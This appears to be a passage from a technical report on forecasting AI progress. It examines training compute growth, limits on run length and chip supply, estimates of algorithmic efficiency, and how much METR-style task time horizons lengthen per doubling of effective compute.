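Spending can also shift towards components that don't raise a chip's peak speed, such as memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. This is partly because each chip now has more memory. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. The extra memory helps a chip serve users and may help it run closer to its peak speed. Spending on memory is therefore useful, even though it makes computing power appear to grow more slowly than spending.

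### How long a run can last

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. An early start allows a longer run, but a later one can use better chips and methods. Suppose price-performance and algorithmic efficiency together grow at a log rate $g$. A run that lasts $L$ years and ends on the chosen date then achieves effective compute proportional to

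$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is highest when $L = 1/g$. With algorithms improving threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, $g$ is 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI reaches the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects runs to hit this limit around May 2027 if they keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year.

Faster progress in algorithms and hardware lowers the limit on how long a training run should last. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and hardware price-performance improved 1.49-fold, the best length would be 4.4 months. Growing budgets would shorten it further if developers had to fix the number of chips at the start, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through.

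Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, which the trend would reach around 2029. Epoch AI gives two 90% intervals for this date, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030, so 2029 is a rough estimate.

Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites recent reports that frontier training has settled at around two months, whereas the extrapolation to 2029 implies runs of about five months by now. If run length stays fixed and the other components keep growing as before, compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold and double every 6.5 months instead of 5.2. In the worked example, the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 6.4 to 7.2 months. Developers could avoid this slowdown only if they can get enough chips to add them faster.

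### Growing faster than the supply of chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about twice as fast as these sales.

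Longer training runs explain part of the gap. If compute grows fivefold a year and runs lengthen 1.4-fold, the chips in use at any one time need to grow only 3.6-fold. To account for the rest of the gap, the largest runs must take a rising share of the world's chips.

*AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run still uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way. If installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the hardware needed for a frontier run grows 3.6-fold, a run would use 15% of capacity after five years. If runs stopped getting longer and training compute still grew fivefold a year, the share would double every year and reach 80% in the same time.

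It is unclear how much the share has risen so far. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.2-fold a year (interval 2.3 to 4.3) to the hardware used to train 19 frontier models, but gives 2.4-fold elsewhere in the same analysis. If the lower figure is right, the share has hardly risen, because Epoch AI estimates that total Nvidia computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. But 2.4-fold growth in hardware and 1.4-fold growth in training length would make compute grow only 3.4-fold a year, well below the 4.8-fold that Epoch AI measured for frontier models. This suggests that the higher figure is closer to the truth.

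Labs can also expand their total compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and the leading ones have been doing so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure was only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-equipped labs together probably had less than half.

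OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total, and their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that growing fourfold a year would then require the whole industry's investment in chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

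More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because the price of renting compute has risen, these figures may be a poor guide to how much faster the two labs' computing power is growing.

### How labs divide their compute

The final training runs of released models use only a small part of a lab's compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of this went to these runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their compute spending.

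These are shares of spending. The shares of operations are probably higher, because failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs tend to leave chips idle more often in experiments than in final runs. However, utilisation is also low in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Denain and Wu assume at most 20% for it, against 15–35% for the main training run. As labs put more of their training budgets into reinforcement learning, they may get fewer operations per dollar even on the same chips.

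The division of compute between research and serving users is less certain. *AI in 2030* puts serving at 60–80% of compute. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving, a serving share of about 40%. The companies may classify their costs differently, and a fast-growing lab's split can change within a year.

Labs could make final training runs larger by using less of their research compute for other work. If OpenAI raised the share it uses for final runs from about 10% to 50%, those runs could be five times as large on the same research budget. That increase would equal one year of growth at the current trend. The shift would also leave less compute for experiments, which could slow algorithmic progress.

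### Sources that can repeat and sources that run out

Better chips and a growing economy can raise training compute year after year. Most other sources have a ceiling, although some are still far from it:

| Source of growth | Can it continue? | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Better price-performance | Yes, for years | At least 50-fold in chip performance, by a theoretical estimate in *AI in 2030* |
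| Economic growth | Yes | A few percent a year |
| A larger share of the economy's output | Until the share stops rising | Depends on what AI earns |
| Longer runs | No | About fourfold, from two months to 8.6 |
| A larger share of a lab's compute for final runs | No | Less than tenfold at OpenAI's 2024 share |
| A larger share of the world's compute for one lab | No | Seven- to tenfold at OpenAI's 2025 share |
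| Lower precision | No | About 1.5-fold from 16 bits to 8 |
| Higher utilisation | No | Less than threefold from 35% |

The ceilings in the table can't all be multiplied together. A longer run on the same chips, for example, also takes a larger share of the lab's compute for the year. If a lab raised the share for final runs from 10% to 50%, with more chips or longer runs, and switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, its training compute would rise 7.7-fold, equal to about 15 months of growth at the current rate.

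The repeatable sources of growth are slower. Price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, and if the economy grows by, say, 3% a year, the two add up to a log growth rate of 0.43, about a quarter of the current 1.61. With only these two sources, training compute would double every 19 months instead of every five.

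## Algorithmic efficiency and its dependence on compute

Better methods are the other source of growth in effective compute. Estimates of how fast they improve range from about 1.6-fold a year to 10-fold or more. In the worked example, the time horizon's doubling time would range from 8.9 months down to 4.7 months across those estimates. The estimates differ partly because they are uncertain and partly because researchers have measured different things at very different scales.

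### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one's performance. If the old method needs 10²² operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 2×10²¹, the gain is fivefold. "Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, so it usually includes the training data.

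The gain can depend on the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function $f$. A model trained with the new method on $C/f(C)$ operations performs as well as one trained with the old method on $C$. If $f$ is the same at every $C$, the method is scale-independent, and one small experiment is enough to measure the gain. If $f$ rises with $C$, a method that gives a small gain in a small experiment can give a large one in a large run. The definition of effective compute assumes that gains are scale-independent.

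### Frontier progress, catch-up and the price of running a model

The growth equation should use the rate of progress at the frontier, which is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. To measure this directly, a developer would have to use last year's methods to train a model as good as today's best. That could cost several times as much as the original training run and produce nothing new, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models instead.

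Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. It is much easier to measure, because a researcher only has to find the smallest training run that has reached a given score by each date. Mertens and colleagues did this for a guessing-corrected score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute required fell 50-fold from early 2023 among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. But they estimate that the methods shared across the field became only 7.5 times as efficient over their study period.

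Catch-up can outpace progress at the frontier because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also requires a better model to copy. A developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ operations can reproduce the resulting model with much less compute, but can't distill it into a better one, even with another 10²⁵ operations.

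The price of running a model has fallen fastest. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On a single benchmark, the fall can be much steeper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, or more than 80-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone.

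These prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, after removing the fall in hardware prices and using only openly released models, which many companies compete to serve.

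Even the adjusted figure is a poor substitute for training efficiency, because developers can cut running costs by spending more on training. A small model trained on far more data than usual can match a larger one and is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, note that frontier developers train on up to 100 times the amount of data that would make the best use of training compute alone. Putting the 13-fold fall in price into the growth equation would therefore be a mistake.

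### Estimates of the yearly rate

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model of how prediction error depends on a language model's size, data and release date. Over 2012–2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2- to 6-fold from a 2024 study. Epoch AI reports that the interval widened to 1.5- to 64-fold with updated data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and it ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is best read as a measure of past progress.

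Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scores behind the ECI. They assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is a model's capability, $F_m$ its training compute, $k$ the effect of compute and $b$ the quality of its methods. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models that were not distilled, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year. If they are right, methods supplied more than half of the 0.55 units that the frontier gained annually.

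Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate of 3.5-fold a year is the part of the growth in METR's time horizons that compute does not explain. Anson Ho, who worked on both of the other studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess was 10-fold a year including post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning. His 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and he stresses that the number is a guess.

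| Source | What models had to match | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, 2022–2025 | about 3.5×, converted | – |
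| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error, 2012–2023, reconstructed | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6×, converted |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The two lowest rates come from experiments in which researchers trained small models. The higher rates come from comparing models that companies released, or from judgment informed by such comparisons.

### Why the estimates differ

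The result depends heavily on how strongly compute raises capability, as does the remainder that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculated. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the three Llama generations to estimate $k$. They got values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply algorithmic progress of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year. They distrust the 20-fold figure, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no good reason to exclude it. Their 95% intervals for the three generations together range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

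Estimates also depend on which models are compared. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold. Catch-up estimates are especially fragile because each one may depend on a handful of models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold, in a year, but the comparison shows only that one company had trained a model less efficiently than another. Researchers can take the median of many such comparisons, and the highest median in Epoch AI's survey is 16-fold a year.

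The studies also measure performance differently. Prediction error on ordinary text barely reflects whether a model can follow instructions or solve hard problems that take many steps, while a benchmark score can rise because developers trained for the benchmark. Later estimates include some gains from post-training, but few developers disclose how much compute they use for it. An efficiency estimate will be too high if it includes the gains from post-training but not the compute used for it.

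Still, a rate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes in algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the rate implies a nearly million-fold efficiency gain, but Epoch AI notes that the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to break down the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023 into the contributions of individual innovations. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. A newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, a better way of encoding word positions 1.44-fold and a better optimiser 1.67-fold. Moving a normalisation step gave the largest gain,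 1.87-fold. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the separate gains overstated their combined effect. Four improvements to the transformer were predicted to give a 3.55-fold gain together but gave only 1.33-fold. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, against a predicted 21.7-fold. Adding rough estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into units) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each unit) brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times too small.

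They found most of the missing efficiency gains when they varied the size of the models. Prediction error above the lowest achievable level fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ for the transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM, where $C$ is training compute. If the two start with equal error and the transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must therefore increase by a factor of about $10^{0.093/0.067}$, or 24, to keep up. The transformer's compute advantage thus more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its training compute. Older and newer transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate.

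The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. In 2022 a DeepMind team, which trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 recommendation wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

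Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 1.3×10²² operations, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Innovation | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything scale-independent | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, a gap that better data or many small innovations might fill.

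The yearly rate also depends on which older method serves as the reference. For example, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design but trained on increasing amounts of compute, becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The same models stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so their growth rate by that comparison is zero. Both calculations are correct, but a developer who already uses transformers could learn only from the second that no new algorithm has appeared.

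These results all come from very small models. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs no more than 20.5 million. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. There is good evidence that the gains grew with scale within the tested range, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 352.

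Newer work suggests that they may have understated the role of scale by treating mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold for 10²² operations and 20-fold for 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their account stops in 2023. Someone who thinks methods have improved quickly can reply that they left out most of the progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of what researchers have measured as better algorithms. Developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

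Patel and Han tested this by training models on every combination of seven training recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave the same benefit as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe the same as a 3.7-fold increase. Using both together gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or only 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold gain found by multiplying the separate gains. Data therefore seems to matter more than the recipe at this scale.

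Patel and Han give several reasons why this could be too low for the frontier. Some innovations help only in larger models or with longer texts, and others made large runs possible without reducing the compute a small run needs. They also didn't test synthetic data or material written by experts. But filtering could help less at the frontier, because large models need more text and can absorb poor text better than small ones.

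The falling cost of matching GPT-2 suggests a similar rate. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a project called nanochat matched it for $73. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a factor of 6 in that 600-fold drop. The remaining factor of 100 works out to 1.9-fold a year, and the author's rough guess is that better data contributed the largest part of this remainder.

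Post-training is a bigger gap in the evidence. In Epoch AI's survey, individual post-training techniques usually improved performance by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and the first reasoning models' gain on difficult science and mathematics questions was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. Gains of that size within a year or two could raise the overall rate of algorithmic progress well above any rate found in the pre-training experiments. However, reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, so part of the gain comes from shifting spending from training to use. Public data are too limited to show how fast post-training improves from year to year.

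Progress would still depend on compute even if much of it came from post-training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it works only if the model already gets some right. Forethought cites evidence that small models gain less from it and stop improving sooner, though no experiment has measured how the gain changes with scale.

### What differences between models can show

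Mertens and colleagues studied why some models score higher than others on MMLU-Pro by fitting an equation with terms for training compute, release period and developer. They treated the variation these terms didn't explain as specific to each model. Across the whole sample, training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and almost half remained unexplained.

Their figure of 80–90% for the frontier is compute's share of the variation between models, not its share of progress over time. If every model in the sample had come out in the same month, release date would explain none of the differences between them, however quickly methods were improving. The actual sample covers two and a half years, while its models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, so compute had far more scope than release date to explain the differences.

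Mertens and colleagues also break down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which totals 2.5 when measured in log-odds of a correct answer. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own techniques 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3. The result depends heavily on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4×10²⁷ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states only that the largest runs have likely passed 10²⁶. If the estimate were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and most of the apparent inefficiency would disappear. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from the least certain source, and compute was still the largest factor.

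Their estimate of shared progress depends heavily on which models are included. For the full sample, it is 7.5-fold between periods about 1.6 years apart, or about 3.5-fold a year. Between the same periods, it is about 2-fold for major developers alone and about 50-fold for the larger half of those developers' models. All the progress in the full sample came between the first period and the second, with none after mid-2024, but the sample leaves out reasoning models, which were the main advance of late 2024.

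Efficiency also varies widely among models released around the same time. After allowing for release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th percentile from the same developer. Some of this gap comes from specialisation, and some surely comes from errors in the compute figures. Microsoft's models appeared about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, but its Phi series relies on synthetic data, and the compute used to produce that data is not usually counted. The choice of which two models to compare can therefore matter more than a year or two of progress.

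### When compute and efficiency grow together

The results of Gundlach and colleagues give a value for $\eta$, the term in the growth equation for efficiency that rises with compute. Their estimate of 63% a year assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so $\eta$ is $\ln 1.63 / \ln 4.1$, or about 0.35. If compute grew fivefold a year, scaling alone would raise efficiency, measured against LSTMs, about 1.75-fold a year.

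Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every 7 months if compute grows as it did historically, and about every 13 months if compute stays at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017 to 2025. Roughly half of the progress therefore depends on scale, the same share as in the earlier example where a freeze on compute stretched the time horizon's doubling time to 29 months. Even the 13-month figure may be too optimistic for future progress at fixed compute, because most of that gain came from the switch to transformers, which developers can't make again.

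Compute also affects which methods labs discover. A scale-dependent method may look unremarkable in a small trial, so a lab that can't run large ones might discard it. As runs grow, the advantages of such methods become obvious. Forethought observes that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. It also warns that larger runs could make unfamiliar methods worthwhile, so the past rate of algorithmic progress could underestimate the future rate as easily as overestimate it.

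Forecasters who combine figures from different studies can also count the same gain twice. A capability return measured on today's transformers already reflects how well transformers use extra compute. Pairing it with efficiency gains measured against LSTMs counts that advantage again, and with $\eta$ at 0.35 this makes the contribution of compute growth 35% too large. The estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and by Ho, Denain and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare transformers with other transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain why both estimates are so high. Possible explanations include better data and post-training, newer designs whose gains grow with scale, and a capability return higher than either study assumed.

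## Capability gained per doubling of effective compute

The capability return measures how much the time horizon lengthens as effective compute grows. The most direct estimate is 0.454, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by 1.37. A second dataset implies an average return of about 0.62 across model families, with individual families ranging from 0.44 to 0.74. With the same growth in inputs, the horizon would double every 6.5 months at the bottom of that range and every 3.9 months at the top.

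### Why the models must share a recipe

The return is the slope of log horizon against log compute, with methods held fixed:

$$r = \left.\frac{\partial \ln Y}{\partial \ln C}\right|_{A}$$

When algorithmic efficiency $A$ is fixed, a 1% rise in training compute $C$ raises effective compute by 1%, so researchers can measure the return on effective compute by counting ordinary training operations.

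Comparing models from different years would give too steep a slope, because it would include the effect of better methods as well as that of compute. In the worked example, the horizon grows at a log rate of 1.305 and training compute at 1.61, so a line through successive frontier models would have a slope of 0.81, although the true return is 0.454.

Ho and colleagues ran into this bias when they measured how strongly compute raises the capability scores behind the ECI. Their slope averaged 0.168 within families of Llama models but was 0.22 across all models with known training compute. Their regression that included release date implies a slope of about 0.12, but collinearity makes that figure unreliable.

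Even models from one family can differ in more than compute. Distilled small models perform better than their own training compute would allow, which flattens the trend of capability against compute and makes the gain per doubling look too small. It isn't always clear which families have this problem. Whitfill and colleagues considered distillation minimal in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, whereas Ho and colleagues could include that family only in a version of their analysis that allowed distilled models.

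### The Llama and Qwen test

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether a single return fits Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families that differ in their methods. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted

$$\ln Y = c_{f,b} + r \ln C$$

where the constant $c_{f,b}$ can differ for each family $f$ and benchmark $b$, but the slope $r$ is the same for all of them. If different methods had produced different slopes, one shared slope would have fitted badly. In fact it explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants left over (a shared-slope R² of 0.906), across about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

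The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for how Meta had divided its compute between model size and training text. Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the smallest (8 billion parameters) had about 50 times as much text per parameter as the largest (405 billion). Frontier developers have probably kept that ratio closer to constant as they scaled up. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, using the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave the slope of 0.454 used in the worked example.

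A return of 0.454 means that the horizon doubles after $1/0.454 = 2.2$ doublings of effective compute, or a 4.6-fold increase.

The high R² makes the estimate look more secure than it is. The 30 data points come from fewer than 30 models, because a model can contribute one point for each benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues count the evidence as two scale-ups and don't consider it decisive. Both families also date from 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length.

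### A second estimate from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues' results imply another estimate, though they did not calculate it themselves. With their average slope of $k = 0.168$, doubling compute adds $0.168 \times 0.693 = 0.116$ units of capability, which is about 2.8 points on the public ECI. By their formula for converting capability into horizons, the horizon then becomes $e^{3.69 \times 0.116}$, or 1.54, times as long. The return is

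$$r = 3.69 \times 0.168 = 0.62$$

The same multiplication gives a return for each family. The last column of the table keeps the inputs of the worked example, in which training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold:

| Source of the slope | Return | Horizon gain per compute doubling | Compute needed to double the horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.454 | 1.37× | 4.6× | 6.4 months |
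| Llama 3.1 (k = 0.12) | 0.44 | 1.36× | 4.8× | 6.5 months |
| Qwen 2.5 (k = 0.15) | 0.55 | 1.47× | 3.5× | 5.2 months |
| Average of three Llama families (k = 0.168) | 0.62 | 1.54× | 3.1× | 4.7 months |
| First Llama family (k = 0.18) | 0.66 | 1.58× | 2.8× | 4.4 months |
| Llama 2 (k = 0.20) | 0.74 | 1.67× | 2.6× | 3.9 months |

For the two families that both studies used, the benchmark scores imply returns of 0.44 and 0.55, not far from 0.454. Most of the gap between 0.454 and 0.62 therefore comes from the two older Llama families. Three families are too few to establish that the return has fallen over time, and Ho and colleagues distrust the newest one.

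The conversion to horizons adds its own error. Ho and colleagues fitted the factor of 3.69 to models of different ages, a weakness they avoided when they measured $k$. If developers trained newer models specifically for long software tasks, those models' horizons would have grown more than their general capability, and the factor would be too high for a change in compute alone. A return of 0.62 could easily be an overestimate for this reason.

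The doubling times in the table assume that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year at every return, although that rate depends on a return of 0.454. If we instead hold the 6.4-month trend fixed, growth in training compute accounts for 56% of the trend at a return of 0.454, 76% at 0.62 and 91% at 0.74.

### Does the return stay the same as compute grows?

In Whitfill and colleagues' charts, the lines level off somewhat at the top, where the largest models are. The Chinchilla adjustment removes only part of this. They therefore fitted a more flexible curve in which the return changes with compute:

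$$r(C) = \beta C^{\rho}$$

The return is constant if $\rho$ is zero and falls as compute grows if $\rho$ is negative. The best fit had a negative $\rho$ and raised the R² from 0.949 to 0.972, removing nearly half of the unexplained variance. For illustration, a $\rho$ of −0.05 would lower the return by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. After a 10,000-fold increase, about as much as frontier training compute has grown since 2020, a return of 0.454 would fall to 0.29.

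A strong bend is hard to reconcile with the trend in horizons, which has become steeper since 2023. The trend could have steepened despite a falling return if effective compute accelerated by more than enough to compensate, or if new methods raised the return. The levelling off could also come from the benchmarks used to estimate the horizons, if the largest models were approaching the maximum scores.

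Theory explains the shape of the relationship better than its size. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* models a task as a chain of steps, in which halving the error rate doubles the horizon. It calculates that halving errors takes roughly 90 times as much training compute if task errors fall in line with prediction error under Chinchilla's scaling law. The return would then be $\ln 2 / \ln 90$, or 0.15, a third of the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues measured. With the inputs of the worked example, the horizon would double every 19 months. Since the measured return is higher, the errors that ruin tasks must become rarer much faster than errors in predicting ordinary text. Better models may also be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, which the chain of steps leaves out. Until someone explains the difference, theory provides little reason to expect the measured return to persist at larger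 scales.

New training methods can change the slope too. Ho and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress assumes that gains are the same at every scale, but they point out that a method could make the line steeper. They couldn't test this because they lacked frontier models trained at very different scales. Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. In the chain-of-steps model, switching from LSTMs to transformers would therefore have raised the capability gained per doubling by 39%. Reinforcement learning might also steepen the line, given the evidence that small models gain less from it.

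A much larger set of models shows that the effect of new methods depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of openly released models on six benchmarks. At each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after post-training. This upper boundary follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. They fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected share, but on difficult mathematics the boundary kept moving up.

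Zhang and colleagues also found that models with only pre-training scored close to the boundary on a knowledge test but far below it in mathematics. METR's software tasks are probably more like the mathematics test, because developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer. If so, the gain per doubling of effective compute measured on 2024 models may be out of date for the time horizon, even if compute still predicts knowledge scores well. The rising boundary doesn't show whether post-training changed the slope or only raised the whole line.

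### When each doubling gets easier or harder

The return could also change as tasks get longer, because going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may not require the same improvement in a model as going from one month to two. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model that extrapolates METR's horizons, lets users make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, equally hard or harder.

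One factor, $d$, is enough to express the idea. If the first doubling takes $s$ doublings of effective compute, the second takes $sd$, the third $sd^2$, and so on. The first $n$ doublings together take

$$s\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

With $d$ equal to 1, this is simply $sn$, and the return is constant. With $d$ below 1, the total never exceeds $s/(1-d)$ however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. The table shows three illustrative values of $d$, starting from a return of 0.454 and with effective compute growing almost 18-fold a year, as in the worked example:

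| Factor d | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 6.4 months | 5.3 years |
| 1.1 | 15 months | 8.5 years |

Ten doublings would lengthen a horizon of one work week to about 20 working years. With $d$ at 0.9, the horizon would become infinite after 5.3 years. A change in $d$ that is too small to notice over two or three doublings changes the time needed for ten doublings by years.

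The AI Futures Project assumes by default that doublings of the time horizon get easier. It reasons that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and that no finite horizon could describe such systems. This is a fair argument about where the trend ends, if AI gets that far, but it doesn't show that doublings have already started to get easier or how soon they will.

In METR's formula, the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with finite ability $\alpha$ has an infinite horizon only if $\beta$ falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder for it. If models were approaching that point, newer ones should have a smaller $\beta$. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which fits a separate $\beta$ for each model, with one that uses the same $\beta$ for all models. The shared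 $\beta$ predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures. This is only weak evidence against a fall in $\beta$, because separate estimates are noisier and could predict worse even if $\beta$ were slowly falling.

The difficulty of past doublings also didn't change by a steady factor, as the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes shows. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the roughly straight relationship found so far, and think there could be more flat stretches or some steep ones. On a steep stretch, the measured return would drop even if the models kept improving as fast as before.

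### The same progress on other scales

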